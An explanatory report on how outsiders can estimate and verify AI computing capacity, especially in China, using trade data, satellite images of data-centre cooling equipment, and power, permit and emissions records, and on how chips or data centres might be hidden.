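According to the US Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the direction of three people, including a co-founder of Super Micro, the American manufacturer. The indictment alleges that the three used forged documents to present this company as the final user while a shipping firm repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

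Super Micro, the manufacturer, audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a warehouse with non-working replicas and used thousands of them during the scheme. Before a US Commerce Department inspection, one defendant and a broker allegedly moved labels and serial numbers onto the replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026), and prosecutors haven't charged the company.

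If the allegations are true, the defendants used dummy servers to fake the presence of real ones in Southeast Asia and hide evidence that the real ones were in China. The dummies were cheap compared with the real servers. At an assumed price of $1,000 each, chosen for illustration, 3,000 dummies would cost $3 million, about 0.1% of what the buyer spent on real servers. The best way for inspectors to detect the dummies would have been to switch some of the machines on, because a dummy can't do calculations.

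The scheme also required many people to keep quiet, including the buyer's executives, brokers and a logistics firm. The buyer bought more servers than it could store or use, according to a passage of the indictment that Epoch AI quotes. Anyone comparing its purchases with its data centres could have noticed the excess.

Regulators may eventually be able to check a chip's location directly. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports growing interest in location verification among American policymakers. In one version, a computer at a known place sends a chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the computer is in Singapore, a chip that replies that quickly can't be in China. A dummy chip couldn't reply. But outsiders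 would learn the results only if the regulator or the chip company published them.

Traders can also fake trade. In early 2013, Chinese firms exaggerated their exports to Hong Kong to get money into China despite its capital controls, sometimes by sending the same electronics over the border repeatedly. Analysts became suspicious because Hong Kong recorded far smaller imports from China than China reported exporting. A government that wanted to appear to have more chips could inflate its import figures just as easily, but they would then exceed the exports its trading partners recorded.

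### Chips that customs data miss

Chips that a country makes for itself never cross a border. In China most of these are Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei doesn't publish how many it makes. You et al. combine outside estimates to conclude that it made about 450,000 in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025. Estimates for 2025 vary widely. SemiAnalysis put the total at about 805,000, while the US Commerce Department put it at 200,000, though the department may have been counting only chips made entirely within China.

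The figures from You and colleagues amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents of computing power in 2024 and 530,000 in 2025. The total of 710,000 is slightly more than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling over the two years. Federal Reserve staff (2026) cautiously treat the systems that outsiders have verified as a lower bound on China's computing capacity.

Some Ascend chips contained silicon that Huawei wasn't allowed to buy. US rules stopped TSMC from making chips for Huawei in 2020. In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC-made die, the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. The design matched one that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied having any business with Huawei. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million dies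 of this design.

Mirror statistics can't reveal this method. Taiwan could record the dies as exported processors and China could record them as imported processors, both correctly, because the alleged deception was about the customer, and customs totals don't name customers. Investigators caught it because a die carries physical signs of who made it. Huawei couldn't remove these signs without damaging the chip, but outsiders needed a finished chip to find them.

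### How suppliers' totals limit what can be hidden

A secret chip programme still needs parts. Huawei's newer 910C uses two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, fast memory that sits beside the processor. If Huawei has *D* dies and *M* memory stacks, the number of 910Cs it can make is at most

*N* = the smaller of *D*/2 and *M*/8

At two dies and eight memory stacks per chip, an estimated 600,000 Huawei 910Cs in 2025 (You et al.) would require 1.2 million dies and 4.8 million memory stacks. Die imports are a poor limit on production, because Huawei also gets dies from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. Memory imports are a better one, because the three companies that lead the market are all outside China and know how much they have sold there. But Huawei could have stockpiled memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, so its 2025 production could exceed what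 that year's imports would allow.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. A large hidden source of Huawei's Ascend chips would therefore require a large hidden source of memory, and memory factories are expensive and depend on specialised machines.

Global chip sales also limit how much compute can be smuggled, because smuggled chips are part of the same total. By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute. If those companies do have their chips, all other owners, including smugglers' customers, share the remaining 29%. This limit is loose, since Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is only about 3% of the world total, but it rules out a secret stockpile in China as large as America's.

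However, chips that have been sold may not have been delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives released records of licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips intended for China. Officials had marked the entries "Approved, not shipped". According to Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026), Reuters also found that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so this legal stockpile was nearly as large as Epoch's median estimate for smuggling, but it added nothing to the compute running in mainland China.

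Suppliers' share prices can reveal a secret purchase even when nobody publishes the sales. In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, correctly identified lithium as the fuel in American hydrogen bombs by comparing the share prices of companies that produced the possible materials. He saw that shares in Lithium Corporation of America had risen sharply. RAND withdrew and destroyed his paper. The economist Joseph Newhard repeated the analysis in 2014 and found that the company's shares had gained 461% over 1954.

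Alchian succeeded because there were few possible materials and a small company's fortunes depended on one of them. A secret order for $1 billion of chips would barely affect Nvidia's share price, but it might transform the business of a small company that makes cooling parts, which could show in its share price. Beijing could avoid even that signal by using state-owned suppliers whose shares aren't traded.

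## Can a large AI data centre be hidden from satellites?

Trade records can show that chips entered a country, but they rarely show which building the chips went to. A developer with many chips needs a building with a large electricity supply and a way to get rid of heat. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts has to shed about 100 megawatts of heat. Most of the cooling equipment sits on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) names this equipment as a key reason outsiders can find large data centres.

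### What shows from above

Construction is the easiest stage to watch. Builders clear the land, lay foundations, put up a steel frame and a roof, and then install the cooling and electrical equipment. The European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels ten metres across, which is enough to show cleared land and new roofs. To count the fans on a cooling unit, analysts need pixels of about 30 centimetres, and they buy those images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. A recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to the Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

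A finished data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish it. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. The backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along the side of the building. The third feature is a substation, which receives power from the grid. American substations are open grey lots full of metal frames and cables, but Chinese ones are often indoors, with only the cables showing. FAS advises that a large building with only lorries and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

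Analysts rarely find a site by looking at pictures alone. Epoch's researchers learned from the *New York Times* that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they matched an Amazon site in Indiana. FAS doubts that anyone can reliably find large data centres from scratch, because the buildings are too generic. A search would also be expensive, since one set of high-resolution pictures of the whole of China would cost about $144 million at $15 per square kilometre, the bottom of FAS's price range. Free Sentinel-2 images can narrow the search, but analysts looking for a secret site would have no press release naming the county.

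Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The figure was 15% in November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Most of the missing sites aren't secret, since Epoch is still extending its search outside the United States. Because of these gaps, a site's absence from the database is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. If a real site had a 46% chance of being listed, its absence would lower the odds that it exists by a factor of only about 1.9 (1/0.54). The absence of a very large site is stronger evidence, because Epoch looks for those first.

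### Turning fans into megawatts

Once they have found a site, Epoch's researchers estimate its power from its cooling equipment. They collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how the heat each one can remove depends on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

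At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. Using its model, Epoch estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit for the building implies. The towers also have to remove heat from lighting and power supplies, and Epoch assumes that Google's facilities use at most 1.2 times as much power as the computers inside them. The computers in this building could therefore use between 175 and 210 megawatts.

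The model isn't always so accurate. Epoch says the true cooling capacity could be as much as double or as little as half its estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. It hasn't seen errors that large in practice, and it expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Its estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures it could compare them with, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems because Epoch had adjusted the model to fit those same figures.

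Misidentifying the equipment can cause a bigger error. Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size. As a result, the model estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious fans outside. Each can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

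### Huawei's campus at Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied the method to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Two buildings in the West zone and two in the South zone looked complete and had dense rows of cooling equipment. In the North zone, one building had only three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and the building next to it had no cooling equipment that the analysts could see.

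Those roofs had not changed for at least six months, so the builders probably weren't just late in fitting them out. Modern AI servers tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. Cottier and Bye therefore concluded that the North zone was unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, and left it out. An estimate of the campus's AI capacity based only on the number of buildings would have been far too high.

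The cooling on the other four buildings could support an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power. If that estimate is correct to within a factor of 1.4, the real capacity is between about 200 and 400 megawatts.

Cottier and Bye also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image showed what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts". Moving blades leave these because a satellite's camera records each colour at a slightly different moment. Vapour and moving fans show that the cooling is on, but not how hard the chips are working. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the campus's page in its online directory, lists the first building as operating from June 2025, the second from May 2026 and the third from August 2026. Builders had started clearing the land in October 2023, so anyone watching had 20 months' notice before the first building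 opened.

Epoch lists only 170 megawatts as operating, rather than 286, for two reasons. First, it assumes that about 76% of the racks hold servers, the reported rate for the wider Horinger New Area, which reduces 286 megawatts to about 217. Second, one of the four buildings wasn't yet running. Epoch expects it to add about 46 megawatts when it opens in December 2026, and subtracting that leaves roughly 170. The occupancy rate is a district average, so Huawei's own buildings could be fuller or emptier. If every rack in the three working buildings were full, they would use about 224 megawatts.

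No photograph shows which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier, using Epoch's estimates of Huawei's sales. That gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Each 910C counts as 0.76 of an H100, so the 910Cs account for nearly all of the total. As a check, they note that Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have taken about 11% of them, which is plausible.

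The result still depends heavily on the type of chip. If Huawei had filled the same buildings with smuggled Nvidia B200s, each using about 2 kilowatts including its share of the server, 170 megawatts would have run 85,000 of them. That is equivalent to about 210,000 H100s, well above the top of the range. The roofs would look the same with either type of chip, though nothing suggests that Huawei did this.

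Two other Chinese sites show how much the chips matter. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* describes a site that probably uses H20 chips, which Nvidia made slower to comply with American export rules. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a campus with Huawei 910C chips that ByteDance may be using.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
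| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 5.3 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 | 123,000 | 1.8 |

Zhangbei and Horinger use almost the same power, but Horinger has about two and a half times the compute. The uncertainty is still small enough for some purposes. For example, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger, and it would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of its range.

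### Checking what builders say

FAS used satellite images to check announcements by the Emirati developer Khazna about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 Khazna announced a 100-megawatt facility with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, and said that work had begun. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed ground, so the claim that work had begun was true.

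In April 2025 Khazna said the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed that the builders hadn't finished the foundations. By late August the steel frame was only nearing completion, and part of the site still had none. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures". Khazna had also first promised that the facility would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but in April it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

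The Ajman images also show the limits of early warning. Two fenced construction yards were visible in May 2024, five months before the announcement, but nobody looking at them then could have known they were for a data centre.

The other case, xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, tests whether images can show how big a working data centre is. FAS identified three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 megawatts and 150 megawatts. The third was about the same size as the 150-megawatt substation, so FAS inferred that it could supply the same amount. This matched the utility's statements that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for another 150 through a new substation. Epoch's cooling model gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, which includes the true figure of 300 but is much less precise than the utility's records.

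Photographs worked better for counting. In 2024 local officials had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI removed the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Turbines are large and stand outdoors, so analysts can count them without modelling what goes on inside a building.

### Hiding a building, or only its purpose

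Syria built a nuclear reactor at al-Kibar, in a dry valley near the Euphrates, with North Korean help. Its builders put extra walls and a roof around the reactor so that it wouldn't resemble the North Korean one it was based on. They also brought cooling water from the river through underground pipes. American analysts could see the building in satellite pictures, but couldn't confirm its purpose until 2007, when they obtained photographs taken inside it during construction.

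So the building was visible, but Syria hid its purpose until someone supplied pictures from inside. A large data centre's purpose is harder to disguise because it produces more heat. Al-Kibar was designed to produce roughly 25 megawatts of heat, less than a tenth of what the cooling on Horinger's four buildings can remove. Even so, 25 megawatts would run about 19,000 H100s, enough to finish a 10²⁵-FLOP training run in about two weeks. A data centre that small could handle training runs that rival the largest of 2024, though not those of 2026.

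In 1998 India hid its preparations for nuclear tests at a site that American analysts already knew. American satellites had photographed similar preparations in 1995 at the site, Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. American diplomats confronted the Indian government with the evidence, and no test took place. When India tried again in 1998, its engineers worked mainly at night and returned their vehicles to the same places before morning, and its scientists wore army uniforms. The CIA had no warning before India exploded five devices that May.

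American analysts were partly to blame. India's ruling party had campaigned on making the country a nuclear power, but an official inquiry found that the analysts had assumed it would act as earlier governments had. The Americans had also let India find out in 1995 what their satellites could detect.

Epoch publishes its whole method, so anyone trying to hide a data centre can learn which features reveal it. This helps them less than the 1995 warning helped India, because a large data centre takes a year or more to build and its cooling equipment stays outside for as long as it runs. India's preparations at Pokhran took weeks, and much of the work could be done at night. There are also far more imaging satellites now. Planet Labs operates more than 200 that can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026).

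Camouflage is another way to hide a building's purpose. During the Second World War, a Hollywood set designer covered the roof of a Boeing aircraft factory in Seattle with a fake suburb of houses and trees made from netting, burlap and wood. The factory could keep working underneath, but a data centre's cooling units need a free flow of air, so covering them in the same way would make the chips overheat.

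### What would burial or disguise cost?

A government could put the whole data centre underground. In Epoch's cost model, a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities and $26 billion for servers and networking. A 100-megawatt site would therefore cost $3.8 billion, including $1.2 billion for land, buildings and utilities. If building underground doubled that $1.2 billion, the total would rise by about a third, to $5 billion. So money probably isn't the main obstacle for a determined state.

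The excavation for an underground data centre is harder to hide than its cost. The 100-megawatt Ajman site covers about 100,000 square metres. Digging a cavern of that area with a 10-metre ceiling would produce a million cubic metres of rock and soil, enough to fill a ten-cubic-metre lorry 100,000 times. Denser racks could make the cavern several times smaller, but the site would still have spoil heaps, tunnel entrances and roads. Using an old mine or an existing military tunnel would avoid much of this, if it were large enough and close to a strong power supply.

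The chips would produce the same amount of heat however small the cavern was. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,200 joules, so removing 100 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10 degrees takes about 2.4 cubic metres of water a second. The operator would need either a river or lake, with pumps and an outlet, or cooling towers on the surface. Either would be a reason to look more closely, and the warm water may also show in thermal images.

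Hiding a data centre in a factory avoids the digging. A steelworks or chemical plant already has a substation and cooling equipment, so adding more would not look unusual. Using an existing building also skips the most visible stages of construction. xAI put its first Colossus data centre in a disused Electrolux appliance factory and had 100,000 chips running there about four months after starting work, whereas the first building at Horinger took 20 months from the clearing of the land.

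But the factory shell did little to disguise Colossus. To run the chips, xAI had to add substations, gas turbines and rows of chillers, and FAS could identify all of them from above. Anyone hiding a data centre in a factory would also have to make the factory look busy, with materials arriving and goods leaving. A factory that really produced those goods would need power and cooling for them as well as for the chips, and if it didn't produce them, its customers, suppliers and former workers would know.

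Burial and disguise are therefore better at obscuring a site's purpose than at hiding the site itself. That can be enough, as it was for Syria until the photographs leaked, but anyone who has been inside could reveal what the site is for.

### Why counts of China's data centres differ fifteenfold

Published estimates of China's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the industry. They count more than 24 gigawatts at over 1,000 facilities, excluding about 20 gigawatts that operators have scheduled and another 30 announced.

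Ordinary explanations fit a gap that wide better than the idea that China has hidden most of its data centres. Many of the sources are in Chinese, several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and ByteDance, the biggest tenant, is private. Analysts may also differ on whether to count data centres that aren't for AI, or buildings that are only planned. Small sites are also easy to miss, and Everlyn and colleagues' figures work out at roughly 24 megawatts per facility, well below the 50 to 100 megawatts at which FAS considers a site large enough to recognise easily.

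China also publicises its large data centres. In October 2026, *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, included a drone photograph of a VNET cloud-computing centre in Ulanqab. It reported that Inner Mongolia's computing capacity had nearly quadrupled in under two years, to 363,000 petaflops (3.63 × 10²⁰ operations a second). That equals about 367,000 H100s if officials measured it in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 183,000 if they used the faster 8-bit format. Epoch's estimates for just two sites in the region, Horinger and VNET's Ulanqab campus, already total the equivalent of 204,000 H100s. So either officials used the 16-bit measure, which seems likely, or Epoch's estimates are too high.

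The disagreement over the national total would still help a concealer. Analysts can't work out how much capacity is missing by subtracting the sites they have identified, because the total might be anywhere in a fifteenfold range. Epoch's figures for Chinese chips, including smuggled ones, imply between 1.5 million and 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At Horinger's 2.1 kilowatts each, these would need 3 to 6 gigawatts, at most a quarter of the capacity that SemiAnalysis counts. China therefore has plenty of ordinary data centres where a modest number of AI chips could be installed without a new building, as long as the power and cooling were good enough.

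### What does an empty data centre cost?

A bluffer could build a data centre without the chips. By Epoch's cost model, a site the size of Horinger's operating buildings costs about $6.4 billion, including about $4.4 billion for servers and networking. The land, building, power supply and working cooling would cost the bluffer only the remaining $2 billion, and leaving out the indoor electrical equipment would save more.

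Two billion dollars is still a lot to spend on a fake data centre. A bluffer might save money by building only the shell, but Horinger's North zone shows why that wouldn't fool a careful analyst. Adding cooling units and running their fans would produce the same coloured ghosts that Epoch treats as a sign of operation. Vapour is harder to fake because the bluffer would have to heat the water.

Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the British built a fake oil dock at Dover from scaffolding, fibreboard and old pipes, to suggest that the invasion would cross the Channel at its narrowest point. It worked partly because British fighters, according to the usual account, let German reconnaissance aircraft fly over it only at great height, where their cameras couldn't pick up the flaws. Someone building a decoy today can't keep commercial satellites at a distance, and their rivals can order as many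 pictures as they like.

Empty data centres can also mislead observers when nobody intends to deceive them. Everlyn and colleagues report high vacancy rates in China, where companies built many facilities for ordinary business customers before the demand for AI arrived. An outsider who assumed that every building was full would overestimate China's compute.

Faking a satellite picture of a data centre costs far less than faking the building. In July 2026, Google paused a feature that added AI-generated imagery to its satellite pictures, after journalists and open-source analysts objected. *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky* (Brumfiel, 2026) quotes one of them calling the opportunities for abuse "literally boundless". An AI-generated image published with the article shows fires on Iran's Kharg Island. A fake like this can mislead people on social media,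 but it is much less likely to mislead an analyst who orders a new picture from one satellite company and compares it with another's, because whoever made the fake would have to tamper with both.

### When satellite companies withhold their pictures

Outsiders depend on a few companies for high-resolution images, and in 2026 the American government asked those companies to restrict them. The United States and Israel had been at war with Iran since 28 February. On 6 March Planet Labs began delaying new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days, and it soon extended the delay to 14. On 4 April it began withholding images of Iran and the conflict region indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March. Shakil (2026), in *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, reports that Planet imposed the indefinite hold at the government's request. Vantor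 said the government hadn't contacted it, but it was already limiting access to parts of the region under its own rules.

American law allows the government to order satellite companies to withhold images, a power known as shutter control. CJR reports that the government has never formally used this power. It may not need to, because it is the companies' largest customer, according to a *New York Times* opinion piece relayed in Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution.

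The restrictions concerned the war, not AI, but the March delay covered the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna was building its Ajman data centre. Anyone could still follow the construction with Sentinel-2, which the *Washington Post* used to check 109 satellite pictures that Iranian media had published of damage to American bases. But Europe isn't a guaranteed alternative. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, says that European export controls also delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after an American request.

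Planet's satellites kept taking pictures throughout. In July the company reopened access to about 250,000 images from 9 March onwards, according to *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026). By November it had restored only part of its Middle East service, and the House Intelligence Committee had asked for a new plan for regulating satellite companies that work with the government.

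A four-month gap in satellite images is a serious loss for journalists trying to establish who bombed a school, because competing accounts take hold within days. It matters much less for a data centre that takes a year or two to build, especially if the missing images appear later. An analyst would still find out that the building had started operating, though perhaps late.

Governments also differ in how much they can restrict satellite images. Washington can press Planet and Vantor to withhold them, but Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, told the *Times* that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered pictures of the places American companies had stopped covering. Beijing has no similar influence over Vantor, which took the August pictures of Horinger, and the American government has good reason to let Vantor keep selling them.

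## Does electricity use give away AI computing?

Satellite pictures can show how much cooling a data centre has, but little about how hard its computers are working. Electricity use is a more direct sign of computing. A chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off, and each switch pushes a small electric charge through a resistance, which turns the energy into heat. Almost all the energy a data centre uses becomes heat, including the energy that drives its fans. A tiny amount leaves as light in the optical fibres that carry the results.

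Someone hiding AI computing can move this heat or spread it over a longer time, but can't compute without producing it. For example, a 10²⁵-FLOP training run that takes a month on 10,000 H100s uses roughly 9 gigawatt-hours. Using 1,000 chips instead would cut the power by nine-tenths, but the run would take almost ten months and give off just as much heat. Newer chips help more, because Nvidia's B200s need about 40% less energy for the same work.

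### What the electricity company knows

Utilities meter their large customers, and they usually learn about a new data centre long before it opens because it needs a grid connection. Some publish this information, as the Memphis utility did for xAI's first Colossus site. Epoch AI also uses new-demand announcements from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States.

Most utilities keep individual meter readings confidential, so outsiders need their cooperation. Even with the readings, it can be hard to pick out an AI data centre. An office uses far more electricity by day than at night, while a data centre's use stays fairly flat. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. So do cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.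 A utility can therefore easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, enough for almost 8,000 H100s, but it would be hard to attribute that load to AI.

Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a site's computing from its energy use, but they expect this rough measure to catch only large violations. The conversion depends on which chips the site uses. At the three Chinese sites compared earlier, an H100-equivalent used between 1.8 and 5.3 kilowatts, so the same power use could mean about three times as much compute at one site as at another.

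National statistics are much too coarse to help. The cooling on Huawei's Horinger buildings could support about 286 megawatts of computers. If they ran at that level all year, they would use

286 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 2.5 million MWh, or 2.5 TWh

China used about 10,400 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to its National Energy Administration. Horinger's share would be 0.024%, or about what the country uses in two hours. China reports consumption growth to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, which is about 10 TWh, so four such campuses could open or close without reliably changing the published growth rate. Even all of China's AI chips, at the 3 to 6 gigawatts estimated earlier, would account for only 0.3 to 0.5% of the total.

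### Permits and power lines

American data centres normally need air-quality permits because their backup generators burn diesel. The application lists the number and size of the generators, often before construction starts. For example, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Mississippi is considering a permit for 50 generators of 3,000 kilowatts each, or 150 megawatts in total, at another company's site in Rankin County. Operators often install enough backup for the whole site, so the data centre probably needs about that much power.

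Epoch AI warns that some sites have far less backup power than their peak demand, and that this is increasingly common at the largest AI data centres. It therefore compares permits with other evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch found six sources for the power capacity of each building, with figures from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

Power lines give another upper limit. The power that an ordinary three-phase line can deliver is about

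*P* = √3 × *V* × *I*

where *V* is the voltage and *I* is the current in each conductor. A 230-kilovolt line carrying 1,000 amperes delivers about 400 megawatts. Analysts can estimate the voltage from the towers and the length of the insulators, since higher voltages need more clearance. But a line can run half empty, and the cables may be underground. FAS adds that a substation next to a data centre may serve a different customer.

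### The turbines that power Colossus 2

SpaceX's Colossus 2 data centre is in Memphis, Tennessee, but its main power plant is about 1.5 kilometres away in Southaven, Mississippi. The grid couldn't supply enough electricity soon enough, so xAI, which SpaceX has since bought, brought in gas turbines on trailers. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that Mississippi lets portable equipment run for up to a year without an air permit. Outsiders therefore had no permit from which to count the turbines. Trees and a fence covered in black fabric hide most of the plant from the road, but the neighbours can hear it.

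In late January 2026, a reporter for the non-profit newsroom Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that 15 of the 27 turbines were running. Public records showed that 18 had run at some point since November, which is consistent with 15 running during one flight. Three outside experts helped interpret the images, so this is a better test of thermal imaging than a camera maker's own examples. But the test covered only turbines, whose exhaust is hundreds of degrees hot. Computer cooling equipment is much cooler and harder to read.

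The flight also depended on local access. Gillies describes in *Inside the reporting* how a winter storm delayed it by about a week and how airspace rules kept the drone too low at a nearby park. A resident across the street let the reporter take off from her garden. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a state can refuse such flights over its territory.

Later turbine counts came from correspondence between regulators and the company's representatives. *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* (Taft, 2026) reports that a public records request produced a spreadsheet that appeared to list each turbine's capacity. There were 46 turbines by early May. In July, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) put the number installed without federal air permits at 59. *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what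 it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this was about twice the number the company had acknowledged. The state's count later reached 69.

The NAACP, an American civil-rights organisation, has sued over the turbines, and the lawsuit may bring out more records. A federal court refused to dismiss it on 30 October, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

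The 69 turbines could generate up to 1,771 megawatts, but Epoch AI puts the IT power of Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. Adding 20 to 50% for cooling and other overheads gives 1,135 to 1,419 megawatts, so the turbines have 25 to 56% more capacity than the site should need at full load. Some are probably spares, and gas turbines produce less in hot weather. Epoch also finds that data centres typically average only 60 to 80% of their capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. An analyst who assumed that all the turbines ran at full power for the computers would therefore overestimate the computing.

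### Detecting the exhaust from space

Outsiders can also detect the turbines without help from regulators. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that measures air pollution over North America every hour. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, and TEMPO can measure one of these, nitrogen dioxide, from the sunlight the gas absorbs.

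Each TEMPO pixel covers about 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so its images can't show individual turbines. Gauld and colleagues averaged its measurements over two weeks, rotating each one so the wind always pointed the same way and the faint plumes lined up. They then subtracted the pollution Memphis had produced before the turbines arrived. They also tested the method on seven power plants with measuring equipment in the chimneys, where its estimates were too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, and corrected the Colossus figures accordingly.

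The plume first appeared in December 2025, a month after the earliest use in Floodlight's records. Emissions were about 530 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour at first and averaged 870, give or take 165, after February 2026. Another power plant nearby emitted only about 21 kilograms an hour, too little to account for the plume.

However, the method worked only because most of the turbines lacked pollution controls. The company's permit for 41 permanent turbines requires equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides. It would allow total emissions of about 47 kilograms an hour, which Gauld and colleagues say is too low for their analysis to detect. Someone hiding a data center could therefore avoid detection by this method by installing standard pollution controls, without losing any computing power. South Korea's GEMS instrument takes similar hourly measurements over East Asia, but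 industrial regions of China have many other sources of the same gas.

### Can satellites see the heat?

Thermal satellites record infrared radiation, which warm surfaces give off day and night. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. This requires images from several times of day, but the American satellite Landsat 8 passes over in mid-morning, when sunlight has already begun to warm ordinary roofs (Friedland 2026).

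Landsat 8's thermal pixels are also 100 metres across. A building with 10,000 H100s might cover 2,000 square metres, or a fifth of one pixel. If its roof were ten degrees warmer than its surroundings, the pixel would read only about two degrees warmer. An earlier poster, Friedland (2025), includes a Landsat thermal image of a large data centre in Atlanta, but the building's location was already known, so the image doesn't show whether an analyst could have found it by its heat.

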